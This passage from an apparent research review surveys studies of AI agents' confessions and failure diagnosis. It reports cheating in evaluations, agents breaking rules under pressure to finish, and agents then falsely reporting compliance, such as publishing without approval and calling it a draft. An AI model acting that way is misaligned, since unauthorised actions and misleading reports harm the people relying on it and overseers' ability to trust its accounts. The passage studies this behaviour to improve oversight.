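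Two smaller pieces of evidence are broadly consistent with these findings. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main results in a limited form with a model of about 8 billion parameters. Its confessions stayed honest when instructions pressed it to lie, except under an explicit jailbreak, but they depended heavily on whether it could check its own work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises related work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also admitted to hidden aims in adversarial tests, which suggests that confessions can sometimes reveal more than a single act.

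### Models without confession training

Models without this training are less forthcoming. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. An automated monitor looked for cheating, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was not the target. All five models cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is more cautious, stating that the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

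Models that did acknowledge the act often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a real misunderstanding. If so, the model has not hidden anything, but it also has no reason to consider what it could have done instead.

Misunderstanding is a less likely excuse in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 open models simulated office tasks that nobody could finish without breaking a rule, such as paying a grant that still needed a second signature. The only way to comply was to stop short and report back. In one condition, called persistence, the instructions told the agent not to stop until the task was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times.

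A language model then judged the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent had broken a rule under persistence but not without it. The totals below combine the counts for the individual models.

| What the final report did | Six models with high violation rates (119 runs) | Six models with low violation rates (59 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported compliance | 49 | 11 |
| Described the act but not as a violation | 44 | 5 |
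| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 17 | 26 |
| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 7 | 17 |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 0 |

The agents disclosed 38 percent of these violations, and the models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to disclose it. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update to thousands of subscribers without the required approval and then reported that it was still a draft. Nobody had asked the agents whether they had broken a rule, so the figures count only what they volunteered and may understate what they would have admitted if asked. Ignorance of the rule explains little, because in 87 of 98 judged runs where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written it down before breaking it.

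These are open models, and current models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, in which agents cheated in 0.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### From admitting a violation to preventing one

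When an agent admits breaking a rule, it identifies the limit it crossed, but a useful counterfactual would also include something that could have kept the agent from crossing it. OpenAI does not ask for such a counterfactual in its confession format, and it says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior".

Lee and colleagues did not ask their agents for alternatives either, but their design gives some idea of which ones would have prevented violations. Agents broke 43.6 percent of the rules that appeared only in a document with persistence, and 32.2 percent without it. Stating the same rule in the user's instructions made a much bigger difference, cutting violations under persistence to 8.5 percent. So "if the user had told me the rule, I would have followed it" would often have been true, even though the agent had usually read the rule already.

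These averages don't show what would have happened in a particular run. Lee and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and 439 pairs of runs had a violation only with persistence. Their published rates imply that roughly 85 pairs had a violation only without it, so chance may explain around a fifth of the 439.

One run with Gemma 4 12B shows why the agent's own "I should have" might not have helped. The agent had to pay a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign in an authorised person's name, but the software rejected the attempt. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for the signature. After the software sent it back to work twice, the agent noted that the emergency payment option was only for payments the bank had returned, but used it anyway. In its final report, it wrote that it had acted "as per the documentation".

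The agent had already stopped and reported the missing signature, although "I should have stopped and reported it" is the obvious lesson for it to draw. Letting it stop might have prevented the payment, but only the people who ran the agent could have made that change.

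## Benchmarks with annotated failures: does reflection find the right error?

A reader of a log can often only guess whether an agent blamed the right step. Some benchmarks make this easier to judge by including annotations, made by people or other models, that mark where each failed run went wrong and sometimes why. The model being tested usually reads a stored run that another model may have produced, so an agent reviewing its own failure might do better or worse than these benchmarks indicate.

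### How BenchTrace works

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,821 annotated trajectories from six kinds of task: text adventure games (Jericho), household tasks (AlfWorld), grid navigation (BabyAI), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), shopping for sets of products, and planning group trips. When an agent stopped improving, a person pointed out its mistake so that it could get further and fail in new ways. The researchers kept only trajectories that added a new failure, so the collection is varied but doesn't show how common each failure is.

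Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately annotated each trajectory. They marked at most three core failures, which are failures that caused the bad result or prevented a much better one. For each failure, they gave the range of steps, the type, and a sentence about what the agent did wrong and what it should have done instead. A human expert settled their disagreements.

The failures fall into three classes:

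- **System failures** are errors of format, such as an empty command.
- **Operation failures** happen in a single step, as when an agent repeats an action that the game has just rejected.
- **Strategy failures** develop over many steps, as when an agent keeps walking back and forth between two rooms.

These classes only partly match the distinction between surface and deep errors. In Jericho, the strategy failures are loops, needlessly long routes and exits the agent never tries. All three are visible in the agent's behaviour, and none involves misunderstanding the goal of the game. An operation failure can also have a deep cause, since an agent that uses the wrong object may have misunderstood the whole puzzle.

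Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B three questions about each trajectory: whether there was a failure (detection), where it was (localization), and what went wrong there (diagnosis). They asked each question separately and gave the model the correct location before asking for a diagnosis.

### Reflection scores

Both models got about 94 or 95 percent of the detection questions right. The question was whether the agent's performance had room for improvement, and every trajectory in the collection contained a failure, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100 percent.

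For localization, the model had to name up to three ranges of steps where better behaviour would have helped most. This is close to asking for a counterfactual. The score compares the model's range with the annotated one:

overlap = steps in both ranges ÷ steps in either range

If the key marks steps 10 to 19 and the model names steps 12 to 21, the ranges share 8 of the 12 steps they cover together, so the overlap is 0.67. An answer needed an overlap of at least 0.6 to pass.

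Each model passed all three questions on fewer than 30 percent of the trajectories. Huang and colleagues call diagnosis the main bottleneck because more reflections went wrong there than at the other two stages. Finding a failure and explaining it were different skills. On group travel planning, where runs lasted only six or seven steps, GPT-4.1 scored 0.95 for locating failures accurately and 0.29 for diagnosing them. On BabyAI, where runs averaged 107 steps, it scored 0.41 for location and 0.77 for diagnosis.

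The diagnosis scores may be slightly too low. The annotated answers include what the agent should have done, but the model is asked only what went wrong. It could describe the mistake correctly and still lose marks for not mentioning the alternative.

Huang and colleagues do not report reflection scores by failure class in the main results or the appendix, so we can't yet tell from BenchTrace whether models miss strategy failures more often than single-step ones. The benchmark does contain the annotations needed to find out.

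### Does a correct diagnosis prevent the next failure?

The second half of BenchTrace tests whether an agent avoids a type of failure after seeing an example of it. The agent first learns from a stored trajectory containing the failure, for example by writing a reflection. It may then process up to nine other trajectories that don't contain that type of failure. Finally, it takes over a run that stopped just before the same type of failure occurred. The failure avoidance rate is the share of these test runs in which the agent avoids the failure.

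An agent that avoids an earlier failure can still fail by making a different mistake. It might also have avoided the earlier failure without any memory of it. With Qwen3-32B, an agent with no memory had avoidance rates from 15 percent in AlfWorld to 58 percent in shopping. Reflexion's average across the six tasks was only 1.3 percentage points higher than the no-memory agent's. On both tasks tested with GPT-4.1, Reflexion did slightly worse than no memory. Some other kinds of memory helped more. In Jericho, for example, a system called ReMem raised Qwen's rate from 30 to 43 percent.

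Huang and colleagues compared the model's reflection on the first failure with what happened in the test run, to see whether better reflections led to more avoidance. They did this only for operation failures. The table splits their results into groups.

| Reflection on the earlier failure | Test cases | Failure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Right place and right diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% |
| Right place but wrong diagnosis | 382 | about 21% |
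| Wrong place, or no failure detected | about 2,600 | 39.6% |

The middle figure is not in the paper. The published rate for reflections that found the right place is 34.6 percent, but this includes the 363 fully correct ones. Removing them gives:

(745 × 0.346 − 363 × 0.485) ÷ (745 − 363) ≈ 0.21

A model that found the right place but misunderstood the problem did much worse than the published comparison of 34.6 with 39.6 percent suggests. Fully correct reflections had the highest rate, at 48.5 percent compared with 37.3 percent for all the others. Correct detection alone did not predict the outcome, but nearly every reflection got detection right, so there were almost no incorrect ones to compare.

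These results fit research on people suggesting that a counterfactual helps only if it identifies the right cause. Huang and colleagues think that locating an error correctly but misdiagnosing it may mislead an agent. That is plausible, since the agent would change the wrong thing at the critical moment.

However, the result is only a correlation, and it combines six tasks with very different avoidance rates. If the model located the error but misdiagnosed it mostly in AlfWorld, where agents rarely avoided failures, the middle group would have a low avoidance rate even if its reflections had no effect. Separate results for each task would help rule this out. The reflections in this analysis seem to be the model's answers to the three questions, which may differ from the notes the agent kept in memory.

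The counts also complicate the claim that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. For these single-step failures, the model detected a problem in 3,302 cases but found the right step in only 745. It then diagnosed about half of those correctly. The scoring may partly explain why so few were located, because an answer that names two steps, including the right one, has an overlap of only 0.5 and is marked wrong.

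The annotations also have weaknesses. The two annotating models' agreement on failure types ranged from a kappa of 0.23 in BabyAI to 0.64 in shopping. The human expert settled their disagreements but might have missed mistakes that both models made. In cases where a human and Claude agreed, the program that checks whether an agent avoided a failure was right 82 percent of the time, but only 74 percent of the time for strategy failures. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B date from 2025, so current models may well score higher.

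### Lessons that are too specific

A correct lesson can still fail to help with other tasks. Huang and colleagues give an example from Detective, one of the Jericho games. After dying in the restaurant, the agent told itself in one reflection to go west to the street, search the mayor's home first and stay out of the restaurant. Like "go to desk 1" in the AlfWorld run, this advice is useful only for another attempt at the same task. In a more general reflection, the agent advised itself to examine objects that characters hand over, read any documents and avoid repeating actions that achieve nothing.

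The researchers tested this by giving agents one trajectory from a Jericho subtask and then having them work on a different one. An agent without memory earned 23.9 percent of the available points, and all six systems with memory did worse, scoring from 17.6 to 23.0 percent. AutoSkill scored lowest but had the highest avoidance rate (46 percent, compared with 27 percent without memory). It seems to have learned to avoid the mistake while getting worse at the rest of the game.

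This is suggestive, but the groups were small and the disadvantage mostly disappeared after agents had seen ten trajectories. Huang and colleagues also conclude that agents forget early lessons as more trajectories intervene, but their baseline casts some doubt on this. When the same Jericho trajectory served as both lesson and test, the avoidance rate of the agent without memory fell from 23 percent in the shortest sequences to 8 percent in the longest. That agent had no lessons to forget, so the test cases in the longer sequences may have been harder.

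### Finding the decisive step

Other benchmarks mainly test whether a model can locate the error. Who&When, from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A model reads the transcript of a run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. When the benchmark appeared, the best method found the exact step in only about 14 percent of runs.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, tried to improve on this by tracing how information moves through a run. Their system, DeFA, works in four stages:

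1. A model links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used.
2. It flags steps that may conflict with the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each possible error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it.
4. It compares the candidates and chooses the step where a feasible correction would have turned the failure into a success.

One Who&When run shows why the links are useful. The task was to count the films that appear in two rankings. An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table at step 12. Another agent, Assistant, used it to compare the rankings at step 16, and the system answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but Assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten.

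The counterfactual "If the system had answered six" is true but only restates success. "If WebSurfer had found a better table" doesn't help, because the table already contained the right information. "If Assistant had included *Demon Slayer* in the top ten" changes the count to six, so DeFA chose step 16, as the human annotators had. This identifies what went wrong but doesn't explain why Assistant misread the table. DeFA also doesn't run the correction and only reasons about whether it would have worked. That matters less here, where anyone can check the count, than in a long programming task.

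*Who&When Pro* (July 2026) provides more reliable labels for 12,326 failed runs. Its creators start with a successful run, replay it up to a certain step and insert an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, they keep the result only if the error makes the run fail. They therefore know where the failure started and which of 18 types of error caused it.

Deng and colleagues tested three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on all of Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. The table gives the range across the models.

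| Benchmark and method | Exact step | Within three steps | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, reading the whole transcript at once | 15–18% | 61–73% | not tested |
| Who&When, DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | not tested |
| Who&When Pro, reading the whole transcript at once | 68–72% | 89–92% | 26–28% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 76–80% | 93–95% | 34–41% |

Newer models that simply read the transcript barely beat the 2025 record on Who&When. But about 30 percent of their answers were off by exactly one step, so they may have had trouble counting steps or deciding which of two neighbouring steps to blame. DeFA's large advantage almost disappears when answers within three steps of the annotated error count as correct. Even DeFA found the exact step in only 17 percent of Who&When runs with more than 32 steps.

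The much higher scores on Who&When Pro don't necessarily mean that models are now good at finding natural failures. The benchmark inserts errors into successful runs, where they may stand out, and many of the runs are short. Inserting errors also seems better suited to errors that begin at one identifiable point than to a misunderstanding that affects the whole run.

Even on these easier runs, the models usually chose the wrong type of error. Some of the types may overlap, so a wrong label doesn't always mean a wrong explanation. But the large gap between accuracy on the step (about 70 percent) and on the type (27 percent) supports BenchTrace's finding that a model can locate a failure without being able to explain it.

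Deng and colleagues also tested whether better diagnoses led to better work. They used DeFA to replace the failure analysis in Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from earlier runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points in four comparisons. Because the researchers deliberately changed the diagnoses, this is better evidence of a benefit than BenchTrace's correlation. But it doesn't show which part of the diagnosis helped, and DeFA's more detailed analysis could have contributed in other ways.

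### Failures that arise naturally

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of coding, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. Six models then tried to find these mistakes in a benchmark called Traverse. The best scores for finding the exact step were 27 percent on coding tasks and 32 percent on terminal tasks, although the best models came within three steps about half the time.

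Traverse also includes successful runs, so it tests whether models can tell which runs are faulty. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the faulty coding runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty ones. Unless someone tells these models that a run failed, they may miss the failure and never imagine an alternative.

Rahman and colleagues also come closest to measuring whether failures start with deep errors. Mistakes in reasoning and planning made up 46 percent of first mistakes but only 35 percent of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24 percent of first mistakes and 45 percent of all mistakes. Most faulty actions resulted from earlier mistakes, so an agent that reflects on its most frequent mistakes is likely to focus on symptoms.

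However, reasoning mistakes include shallow ones, such as false assumptions about a file, as well as misreadings of the task. Language models assigned the categories, and two of them agreed reasonably well on broad families (kappa 0.66) but poorly on specific types (0.30). The results are therefore not a reliable measure of how often agents misread their instructions.

When there was no error message or other visible problem, the agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In about 43 percent of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. For these runs, there may be no good counterfactual that changes only one action.

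People often blame circumstances after they fail, so Rahman and colleagues included a category for agents that wrongly blamed the task or environment. The models that labeled the 6,967 mistakes never used it. Agents may seldom make excuses, or some excuses may have gone unrecorded because each mistake received only one specific label. *Verifying the Verifiers*, which covers software tasks, reports that weaker models reviewing failed runs too often blamed a faulty task when the agent was responsible.

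### Which step should count as the right one?

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), models found only 8 percent of the early errors made by one agent system, Magentic-One, compared with 52 percent of the late ones. Late errors tended to leave clearer evidence, such as conflicting information, which could explain the difference even if models don't share people's common tendency to focus on the last thing that went wrong. For two other systems, accuracy was about the same throughout the run.

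*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite problem. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-4o often blamed one of the first two steps, while the answer key marked the step where the agent gave up. A rule that always chose the last step did better. But the prompt had not explained this convention. When the researchers explained it to another model, the average position of the step it chose moved from 28 percent to 73 percent of the way through the run. An apparent bias towards early or late errors can therefore come from how the benchmark defines the right answer.

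Even with a clear definition, annotators can mislabel the cause of a failure if they only read transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that a reader cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked such labels by restarting failed coding runs from different steps. Of 162 first mistakes named by four models, including GPT-6 Astra, only 7 matched the point where the agent's chance of success fell most. A human annotator's labels matched in 2 of 23 cases, so a model that disagrees with human labels isn't necessarily wrong about the cause.

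## Experiments that change whose failure the model is judging

An answer key can show that a model blamed the wrong step, but not whether it would have judged the same failure more accurately if it had been someone else's. Researchers can test this by keeping the failure the same and changing whose it is, or whose it appears to be. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, this change often altered the model's verdict but did not always improve it.

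### Blame when the cause is unclear

Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures but to blame other people for theirs. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) tested models for this tendency with 200 short records of failed interactions. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure open. The request comes from a human in half of the records and from another agent in the rest.

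In one record, Agent A asks Agent B to "clean up the code" in a file, and Agent B deletes imports and a function that it considers unused. Agent A probably wanted the program to keep working exactly as before. The request was vague, but Agent B could have asked what Agent A meant.

Each model judged each record twice, once when told that it had carried out the actions itself (the actor role) and once when told that it was reviewing another agent's actions (the observer role). Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (such as the request). In the table, a "predicted shift" means that the model chose an external cause as the actor and the internal cause as the observer. Each set contained 100 records, so the figures are percentages.

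| Model | Human-agent: predicted shift | Human-agent: opposite shift | Human-agent: agent blamed in both roles | Agent-agent: predicted shift | Agent-agent: opposite shift | Agent-agent: agent blamed in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 31 | 8 | 31 |
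| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 29 | 3 | 32 |

If the models had just been inconsistent, shifts in the two directions should have been about equally common. The predicted shift was much more common in nearly every case, so the role made a difference. The exception is GPT-5.1 with human users, where 5 shifts in the predicted direction and 1 in the opposite direction could easily be chance.

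But even in the actor role, every model blamed itself more often than not when the other party was human, whereas all of them mostly blamed external causes when it was an agent. With a human, the rate of self-blame ranged from 55 percent for Qwen3-4B to 95 percent for GPT-5.1. For five of the six models, the difference between the human and agent sets was larger than the effect of changing roles, although the two sets also contained different failures.

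GPT-5.1's readiness to blame the agent might come from training that makes models deferential to users. It might also be reasonable, because for the human-agent records GPT-5.1 was instructed to have the user leave out a constraint "that seems obvious to a human". If the constraint really was obvious, the agent should have noticed it.

### Training a model to argue with itself

To test whether a diagnosis was correct, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They used financial questions and database queries, in which one program retrieves evidence and an agent uses it to work out the answer. They labelled the cause external if necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. Cases with sufficient evidence and a correct answer got a third label.

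Their remedy has the model reason in three steps:

1. It states a position that fits its role. An agent defending its own work might complain that the documents are incomplete.
2. It considers the opposite position and checks the evidence again.
3. It reconciles the two, names a cause and chooses what to do, such as searching for more evidence or revising its calculation.

GPT-5.1 wrote two examples of this reasoning for each training case, one as a defensive agent and one as a critical reviewer. Both had to end with the same correct label. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these examples and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

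reward = format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct cause, finance | Correct cause, databases | Answer score, finance | Answer score, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added roles | 51.2% | 33.0% | 62.0 | 54.7 |
| Defensive and critical roles | 50.0% | 35.4% | 62.5 | 55.1 |
| Both roles, prompted to use the three steps | 57.6% | 45.8% | 67.3 | 59.2 |
| Trained on the three steps | 71.2% | 61.4% | 72.1 | 63.5 |

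Training also reduced the predicted shift in blame, from about 22 percent of cases with the two roles to 5 percent in finance and 10 percent in databases. The finance result is convincing. The database result is less so, because the trained model was less accurate than either of two strategies that give the same answer every time. Always answering "no error" would have been right 65 percent of the time, since 672 of the 1,034 database cases contained no error. If the accuracy figure covers only the failures, always blaming the agent would have been right 77 percent of the time.

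On the ambiguous agent-agent records, training cut the predicted shift from 29 to 11 percent. The trained model is more consistent, but these records can't show whether it is more accurate because they have no right answer. GPT-5.1 was extremely consistent about human users only because it blamed the agent nearly every time.

Adding a critic without the three steps had mixed results. In three larger models, the change in diagnostic accuracy ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 8. GLM-4.6's diagnoses became slightly less accurate on both tasks, and on the finance task its diagnosis changed with its role in 53 percent of cases. Final answers improved in all six comparisons, but by at most 3.5 points.

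In a simulated negotiation, a seller earned $164 in total when it reflected alone, $157 without reflection, and $135 when it discussed its strategy with a critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the disagreement made the seller indecisive. That is possible, but negotiations took about as long with the critic (5.16 turns on average) as with solo reflection (5.08), so there is little sign of extra hesitation. A more basic problem is that a critic told to find fault will do so even when there is none, which makes its objections less informative.

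### The same mistake under another label

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) varied the apparent source of a single wrong claim. The researchers planted an error such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a memory block. The table shows how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, with 30 tasks in each row.

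| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated by the calculator | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

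In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant increase, and the largest increase was 93 points. Repeating a claim draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also had Qwen repeat the claim inside its own reasoning. Qwen then flagged 23 percent of the errors, barely more than without the repetition.

They conclude that models fail to correct themselves largely because of how the software labels each message, but their own tests complicate this. Putting the claim in square brackets, with no new source, raised Qwen's rate from 17 to 33 percent. Putting it in a system message gave 30 percent when the label was a made-up word and 70 percent when it was "memory". So for Qwen, most of the benefit of the memory label came from the word itself rather than the type of message.

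Flagging an error is also different from recovering from it. When the claim appeared only in their own reasoning, Qwen still reached the right final answer in 77 percent of the maths tasks and Llama in 70 percent, because they often recalculated without mentioning the mistake. No outside label significantly changed the share of right answers. With the memory label, Llama flagged 87 percent of the errors, but its share of right answers fell to 57 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Explicit flagging could still be useful in a reflection loop, since a silent recalculation leaves no lesson to store.

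Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this design a provenance swap, because the content stays the same and only its source changes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a similar swap with 14 open models and measured whether they reached the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's) ÷ (share corrected when the error is the user's)

A hypothetical model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors by the user but only 28 of the same errors in its own text would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The measured average was 64.5 percent. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and in a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every planted error under every label. The effect may therefore matter less for current agents, many of which use reasoning models.

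Labeling a claim as coming from an outside source did not by itself make models more trusting. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen adopted a wrong claim about 83 percent of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but almost never when it came from memory. Qwen adopted 70 percent of the wrong claims from memory once the researchers added an instruction to treat the memory as true. Developers who tell an agent to trust its stored reflections may therefore make it less likely to reject mistaken ones.

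### When people and models revise the same answers

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Five models and groups of 10 to 15 crowdworkers did the same revision task. They first answered questions and then saw an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, which they could keep or change.

Participants answered three kinds of question. In one, they rated how positive a film review was from 1 to 10. In another, they saw a maths problem with a chosen answer, sometimes a wrong one, and picked the reasoning that would lead to that answer. The third was about the order of events.

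People improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent on the maths questions and from 38 to 40 percent on the event-ordering questions, and their error on the film ratings fell by 18 percent. The models' accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction on the maths and event-ordering questions, and all five models got worse at rating films. People changed their answers less often than the models did, but a larger share of people's changes helped.

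Part of the models' decline came from the prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When Tao and colleagues told them to revise only if they found a specific error, they made fewer changes to their film ratings and lost less accuracy. The models also had less room to improve on that task than people did, since even after revising, people rated films less accurately than four of the five models had on their first attempt.

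According to the published prompts, both people and models read that the earlier answer came from "another annotator", apparently even when it was their own. Similarly attributing an answer to someone else increased flagging in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but here the models didn't improve much.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model that sees only its own earlier answer gains no new information about the right one, so revising amounts to answering again. This fits most of their results, although Claude 3.5 did slightly but significantly better on the order of events when it saw its earlier answer than when it just tried again. Their argument doesn't explain why people improved, since they received no outside feedback either. People may have reread the question more carefully. Some of the gain could also have come from seeing other people's answers, if the published averages include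 those revisions. Tao and colleagues do pool revisions made with and without other people's answers when they report how much people agreed.

### How closely this resembles human actors and readers

In the envelope and puzzle experiments, people who had just failed wished for a calculator or more time, while readers wished the character had chosen differently. Li and colleagues found a shift in blame that looks similar, with the model in the actor role pointing more often to circumstances. But they asked the model for a cause, not an alternative, and the two answers can differ. In the "clean up" record, a model could blame the vague request and still think "I should have asked what it covered", which is a controllable counterfactual. Another model could blame the agent and conclude only that it should have deleted fewer lines. None of these experiments asked the models to complete an "if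 only" sentence.

A model in the actor role hasn't experienced the failure. It reads the same record in both roles, so it is more like a reader asked to take the agent's perspective. Human observers answered much like human actors, which suggests that what they knew mattered more than whose attempt it was. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, both roles had the same information.

A closer human parallel is Kahneman and Tversky's car-crash experiment, in which readers who answered for the other driver's family were more likely to imagine that driver being absent. If models followed the same rule, taking the agent's side would make them more likely to imagine the agent acting differently. On the ambiguous records, doing so instead made them more likely to blame something other than the agent.

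Naming the author may have little effect on its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model who had written something barely changed its ratings, but models were more lenient when they rated their own output within the same conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reported a partly different result: a model tended to stick with its earlier answer, but not when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

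Actor-observer asymmetry is also inconsistent in people. The average effect across many studies is close to zero, though the predicted pattern does appear for negative events. *How people explain their own and others’ behavior* reports an experiment in which people explained behaviour in their own words. Actors mentioned a lasting trait in 10 percent of their explanations and observers in 22 percent, while actors referred more often to features of the thing they were reacting to. The two groups hardly differed in their use of other situational explanations. A choice between "internal" and "external" explanations would hide these details.

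People have a strong tendency to credit themselves for good events and blame other things for bad ones. In a meta-analysis of 266 studies, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) found an average effect of 0.96 standard deviations. Li and colleagues tested blame only for failures, so their results can't show whether models do this too. Asking models in both roles to explain successes could test this.

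### Imitation, instructions or shared blind spots

Li and colleagues suggest that models learned from human text to shift blame. Since people don't show the asymmetry consistently, models may instead have picked up a stereotype in which workers are defensive and reviewers are harsh. GPT-5.1 doesn't fit that stereotype when the user is human, because it tends to blame itself, which sounds more like how customer service workers talk to customers.

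Tsui provides better evidence that models imitate the polished answers in their training text, which is different from imitating excuses. Human writers usually present finished answers without their mistakes, and in most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent, so training text does seem to influence whether models correct themselves.

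The role instructions explain the shifts in blame more directly. For the human-agent records, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write one prompt for a helpful assistant and another for a quality reviewer. A reviewer's job is to find faults, so a model might blame the agent because of that job rather than because the work was someone else's. In the tests with defensive and critical roles, the prompt included the attitude, so some of the bias came from following instructions. A fairer test would give both roles the same job and change only who had done the work.

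Instructions can't explain why models flagged more errors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because the request to audit the reasoning was the same under every label. They also don't explain why the models that revised answers in the study by Tao and colleagues so rarely found better ones.

Shared blind spots are a more likely reason for that. If a model makes a mistake because it misunderstands something, it will probably still misunderstand it when acting as the critic. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper, lists this overlap between the writer and the checker as one reason why reflection fails.

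Planted errors are a poor test of this idea because the model might never have made them. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4 to 11 percent, a far less encouraging result than with planted errors, though some of the mistakes may have been hard for any model to catch.

Tao and colleagues found a similar limit when they told models which of their answers to the maths questions were wrong. Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 percent of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 corrected 37 percent. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17 percent, so they must have kept their original answer or been drawn to another wrong one.

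These models no longer had to notice or admit that they had failed, but they still had to think of a better answer, and a new role doesn't necessarily help with that. An agent that takes "the most recent record" to mean the last one in the list may well read the phrase the same way when it reviews another agent's code.

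## Can a model name the change that would have altered its own answer?

When an agent writes "If I had reread the specification, I would have noticed my mistake," it is making a prediction about its own behavior. The prediction may be false even if the specification is clear, because the agent might have misread it again. Anyone with the log can check an admission of rule-breaking, but testing this prediction requires running the model again under the changed condition. This is easiest when the model makes a single decision, because each rerun then requires only one more answer.

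### Validity and minimality

In the usual test, a model reads some facts and makes a decision. It then rewrites the facts so that it would have decided otherwise. Researchers then show the rewritten version to a fresh copy of the model, which can't see the first decision. They call this version a self-generated counterfactual explanation because it is supposed to reveal what the decision depended on.

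*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg. A doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict a low risk. The model replies that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 mmHg.

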